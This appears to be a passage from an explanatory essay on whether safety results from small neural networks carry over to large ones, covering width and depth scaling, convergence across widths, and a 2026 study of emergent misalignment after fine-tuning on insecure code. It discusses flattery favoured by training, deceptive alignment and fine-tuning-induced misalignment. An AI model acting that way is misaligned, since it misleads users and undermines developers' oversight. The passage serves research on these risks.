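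How to scale depth is less settled. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total. If 100 layers each add a vector of length 1, the total has length 100 when the vectors all point the same way and about 10 when their directions are random. To keep the total's length near 1, each vector must be divided by the depth in the first case and by the square root of the depth in the second. Both rules give a stable limit as depth grows, but according to work from 2025 that Simon and colleagues cite, they lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. A shallow model can therefore stand in for a deep one only if both follow the same rule, and theorists don't yet know which rule matters more.

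For fine-tuning, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) extends the maximal-update analysis to low-rank adapters. The best learning rate either stays about the same across ranks or scales as 1/rank, depending on the adapter's initialization and output scaling. In one configuration, a rate tuned on the adapter also works for full fine-tuning. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for depth. In a 1-billion-parameter model, dividing the best rate for an adapter on the last block alone by the square root of the number of blocks gave the best rate for training all of them.

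These rules save a lot of computation, but they carry over a training setting, not the model's behaviour. Two models with the same best learning rate can still answer a question differently.

### Agreement between networks of different widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths under maximal-update scaling, mostly without repeating data, to test whether their behaviour converged as width increased. The loss curves and the outputs on individual test examples converged. Inside the networks, the similarities between inputs, the distribution of activations across neurons and the attention patterns of transformers also converged.

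The width that this took depended on the task:

| Task | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying simple images (CIFAR-5m) | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| Classifying varied photographs (ImageNet) | About 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | About 4,000 | One pass |

On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, and the narrowest fell behind soonest. Part of the gap comes from random variation in the starting weights. This part shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and averaging many networks removes it. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. In a small lazy network, Vyas and colleagues traced this remaining bias to the kernel. Its eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrow networks more of the task lay along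 eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which networks learn slowly.

Networks of different widths agreed less when the data was repeated. After many passes, training loss differed between widths even for the widest networks, although test loss still converged when the labels were clean. When half the labels were wrong, test performance also differed between widths, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wide ones.

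Simon and colleagues have since coined the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the general belief that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. As of 2026, they still describe it as imprecise and unproven.

### The inference to safety

To conclude from these results that a safety finding on a small model also holds for a large one, we need three premises:

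1. A network's behaviour converges as it gets wider.
2. The small model is already close to the limit.
3. The behaviour that matters for safety is part of what converges.

Vyas and colleagues note that their evidence for convergence applies only to a fixed length of training. In practice, developers train larger models for longer. They commonly increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters, which grows roughly with the square of the width. A model ten times as wide then has about 100 times the parameters and trains on about 100 times the data. If the width needed for agreement with the limit grows in proportion to training length, that width rises 100-fold, and the larger model is further from its limit than the smaller one. If it grows only with the cube root of training length, it rises 4.6-fold, and the larger model is closer. Nobody has established which is true of language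 models.

More data can also change which solution training favours, even at the limit. In the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues given earlier, the favoured solution has the lowest score, n × loss + λ × log n. Suppose that human graders sometimes reward flattery. Compared with a simple, honest solution, a more complicated one that flatters when graders would reward it has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity λ higher by 40. With 100,000 examples, flattery lowers the first term by 100 and raises the second by 461, so the honest solution is favoured. With a million examples, it lowers the first term by 1,000 and raises the second by 553, so the flattering solution is favoured. A developer who tested only the smaller run would wrongly expect the larger one to favour honesty. Gradient descent might not switch at the same point, but the example shows why width alone can't determine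 which solution training favours.

The premise that small models are near the limit is plausible for simple image tasks but doubtful for language. Even for one pass through a modest collection of Wikipedia text, agreement required a width of about 4,000. Models with about a billion parameters, such as those in the data-filtering test in the last section, are typically about half that wide and are trained on far larger and more varied data.

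The premise that safety-relevant behaviour converges is the weakest, because Vyas and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary test data. Suppose two networks give identical outputs except on one input in a million, where they differ by 10. Their root-mean-square difference is 0.01, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

An attacker can find a larger gap between two networks by searching for inputs where they differ. Suppose the difference between their outputs is a weighted sum of 10,000 input values, with weights of size 0.01 and random signs. On a typical input of length 1, the networks differ by about 0.01. On the input of length 1 that points in the same direction as the weights, they differ by 1. So networks can converge on each fixed input and still differ greatly on an input chosen after training.

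Rare internal features raise a similar problem. In the infinite-width theory, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so networks of different widths contain the same kinds of neuron in the same proportions. If one neuron in a thousand is of a kind that matters for safety, a layer of 128 neurons has an 88% chance of containing none. A layer of 4,096 contains about four on average and has a 2% chance of containing none. The average statistics of the two layers could still agree closely.

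Finally, some behaviour needs a level of ability that small models lack. A model that completes each step of a task with probability 0.8 finishes a ten-step task 11% of the time, compared with 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. Steady improvement at each step can therefore let a large model routinely carry out a plan that a small model almost never completes. Deceptive alignment would be an extreme case, since it requires a model to understand its own training, so a small model that never deceives its developers may lack the ability to do so.

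### Emergent misalignment by model size

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the most extensive test of how a safety problem varies with model size. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower six of the models scored after fine-tuning on insecure code, in two training runs with different random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.

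| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67. Taken at face value, these results count against testing on small models, because a developer who ran the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model would have seen no misalignment.

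The correlation rests on very few models, though. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for it, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Size also can't be the only cause, since the two DeepSeek models are equally large and one was affected about twice as much as the other. An earlier study they cite found the opposite trend among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but that trend was not significant.

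They suggest that models need more than about 200 billion parameters to become misaligned reliably. Their second experiment makes such a general threshold unlikely. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, though the larger ones did so more strongly, with a correlation of 0.90. Medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm, which partly explains the difference from the first experiment. But the 14-billion-parameter model in the last section became misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Any threshold therefore seems to depend on the data.

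Differences in learning rate could also explain some of the apparent effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model by rules of thumb, and it may have been too high for the largest models relative to the smaller ones. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Transfer rules don't predict behaviour, but they could help in a cleaner experiment that fine-tunes one family of models at several widths, with learning rates that the theory makes comparable.

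The timing of the misalignment also varied. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after 8 of 40 steps, when it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and lost no more than 10% of task performance. With medical advice, no model could keep 90% of its task performance and avoid misalignment on the same test.

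Less evidence exists on how model size affects the durability of safety training. One finding from small models may not have carried over to large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a report that fine-tuning damaged safety less in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. But DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two models that became misaligned in both runs, are mixture-of-experts models. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But initial alignment didn't predict the gap between the effects of insecure and secure code, so well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

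### Whether larger networks are lazier

In the early theory of wide networks, which uses the 1/√n scaling, training changes each activation less as the network gets wider. If large models followed this rule, their internals would look more like those of a random network as they grew, and interpretability would get harder just as models became more dangerous.

The n copies of the two-weight model show that this depends on the scaling and not on size itself:

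| Number of copies | Kernel growth with 1/√n | Kernel growth with 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2-fold |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2-fold |

The experiments by Vyas and colleagues match the right-hand column. In their image classifiers, the activations followed a bell curve before training and a clearly different distribution afterwards. The distribution after training was much the same at every width. The change during training is evidence of feature learning. Agreement between widths would not be enough, because very wide lazy networks also agree with one another.

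Standard scaling doesn't necessarily lead to lazy training either. As the first section explained, networks that use it can learn features at any width if they are trained on cross-entropy with a large enough learning rate.

Large models may still be harder to interpret because they can represent more features and combine them in longer computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand of them may widen with scale. Rich training doesn't close that gap, since it may build more structure than anyone can analyse.

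### Theory as a help to safety

Simon and colleagues expect the results on width to become part of a broader science they call learning mechanics. This science would predict aggregate properties of training, such as the loss, from the architecture, data and learning rule, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate systems that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify which quantities to measure.

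They also hope to give interpretability a firmer theoretical basis. Researchers commonly assume that features are directions in activation space, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, and that each feature matters on only a few inputs. They could use a theory of training to work out when these assumptions should hold. For instance, the earlier derivation for modular addition showed why a lazy network can't learn the waves that a transformer learned, and it didn't require inspecting either network.

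But Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it, and "deceptive" is no easier to define in terms of weights. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. On this view, theory helps safety mostly through interpretability, so how much it helps also depends on progress in interpretability.

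The emphasis on averages is another limitation, perhaps a more serious one for safety. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Greenspan and colleagues want to supply such bounds for interpretability. These would show how much the discarded detail could affect the output when a researcher summarizes a network by a few features.

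In the lazy network with 10,000 neurons from an earlier section, a summary could account for 99.99% of the squared length of the activation vector and still leave out everything the network learned in training. A bound would reveal this omission, which the percentage hides.

Simple bounds of this kind quickly become useless in deep networks. If each of 30 layers can double the size of a change, a small omission in the first layer might grow a billionfold by the last. A useful guarantee requires a reason to expect the effects of small details to stay small. Greenspan and colleagues look for one in renormalization, a set of methods for describing the same physical system at different scales. Physicists average over the finest details, rescale what is left, and repeat. Some quantities grow with each round, and others shrink until physicists can safely ignore them. A detail whose influence halves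 each round retains only about 0.1% of it after ten rounds.

In physics the scale is usually distance or energy. For a language model, the candidates include the length of the text and the order of the kernel's eigenvectors, but Greenspan and colleagues say the right choice is still to be discovered. They treat width as a setting that helps determine whether training is lazy or rich, not as a scale in this sense. They are proposing a research programme, and they promise "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". An attacker would also be harder to handle than a physical system, because an attacker can look for the one arrangement of small details that doesn't average out.

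Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think theory should start from the data. They point out that most current alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing what a model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, and that structure determines how the model behaves in new situations, but developers control only the data. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers use reaction kinetics to get the product they want, and AI developers use scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and data, to get the loss they want. But unlike chemical engineers, AI developers don't know the exact properties of the result in advance.

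Critics doubt that theory is possible or needed. Simon and colleagues discuss the objections that decades of work have produced no complete theory, that language models are too complicated, and that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They reply that partial theories already help with choosing learning rates and tracing outputs to training data, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. These uses of partial theories are real, but they concern efficiency and diagnosis, and none of them predicts whether a model will behave dangerously.

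Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that we should not expect alignment to succeed without an understanding of internal structure, because people did not safely manage earlier dangerous technologies with only a shallow, empirical understanding of them. This is a reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that one will arrive in time. For now, a developer who wants to know whether a safety finding holds for a large model has to test it on that model.
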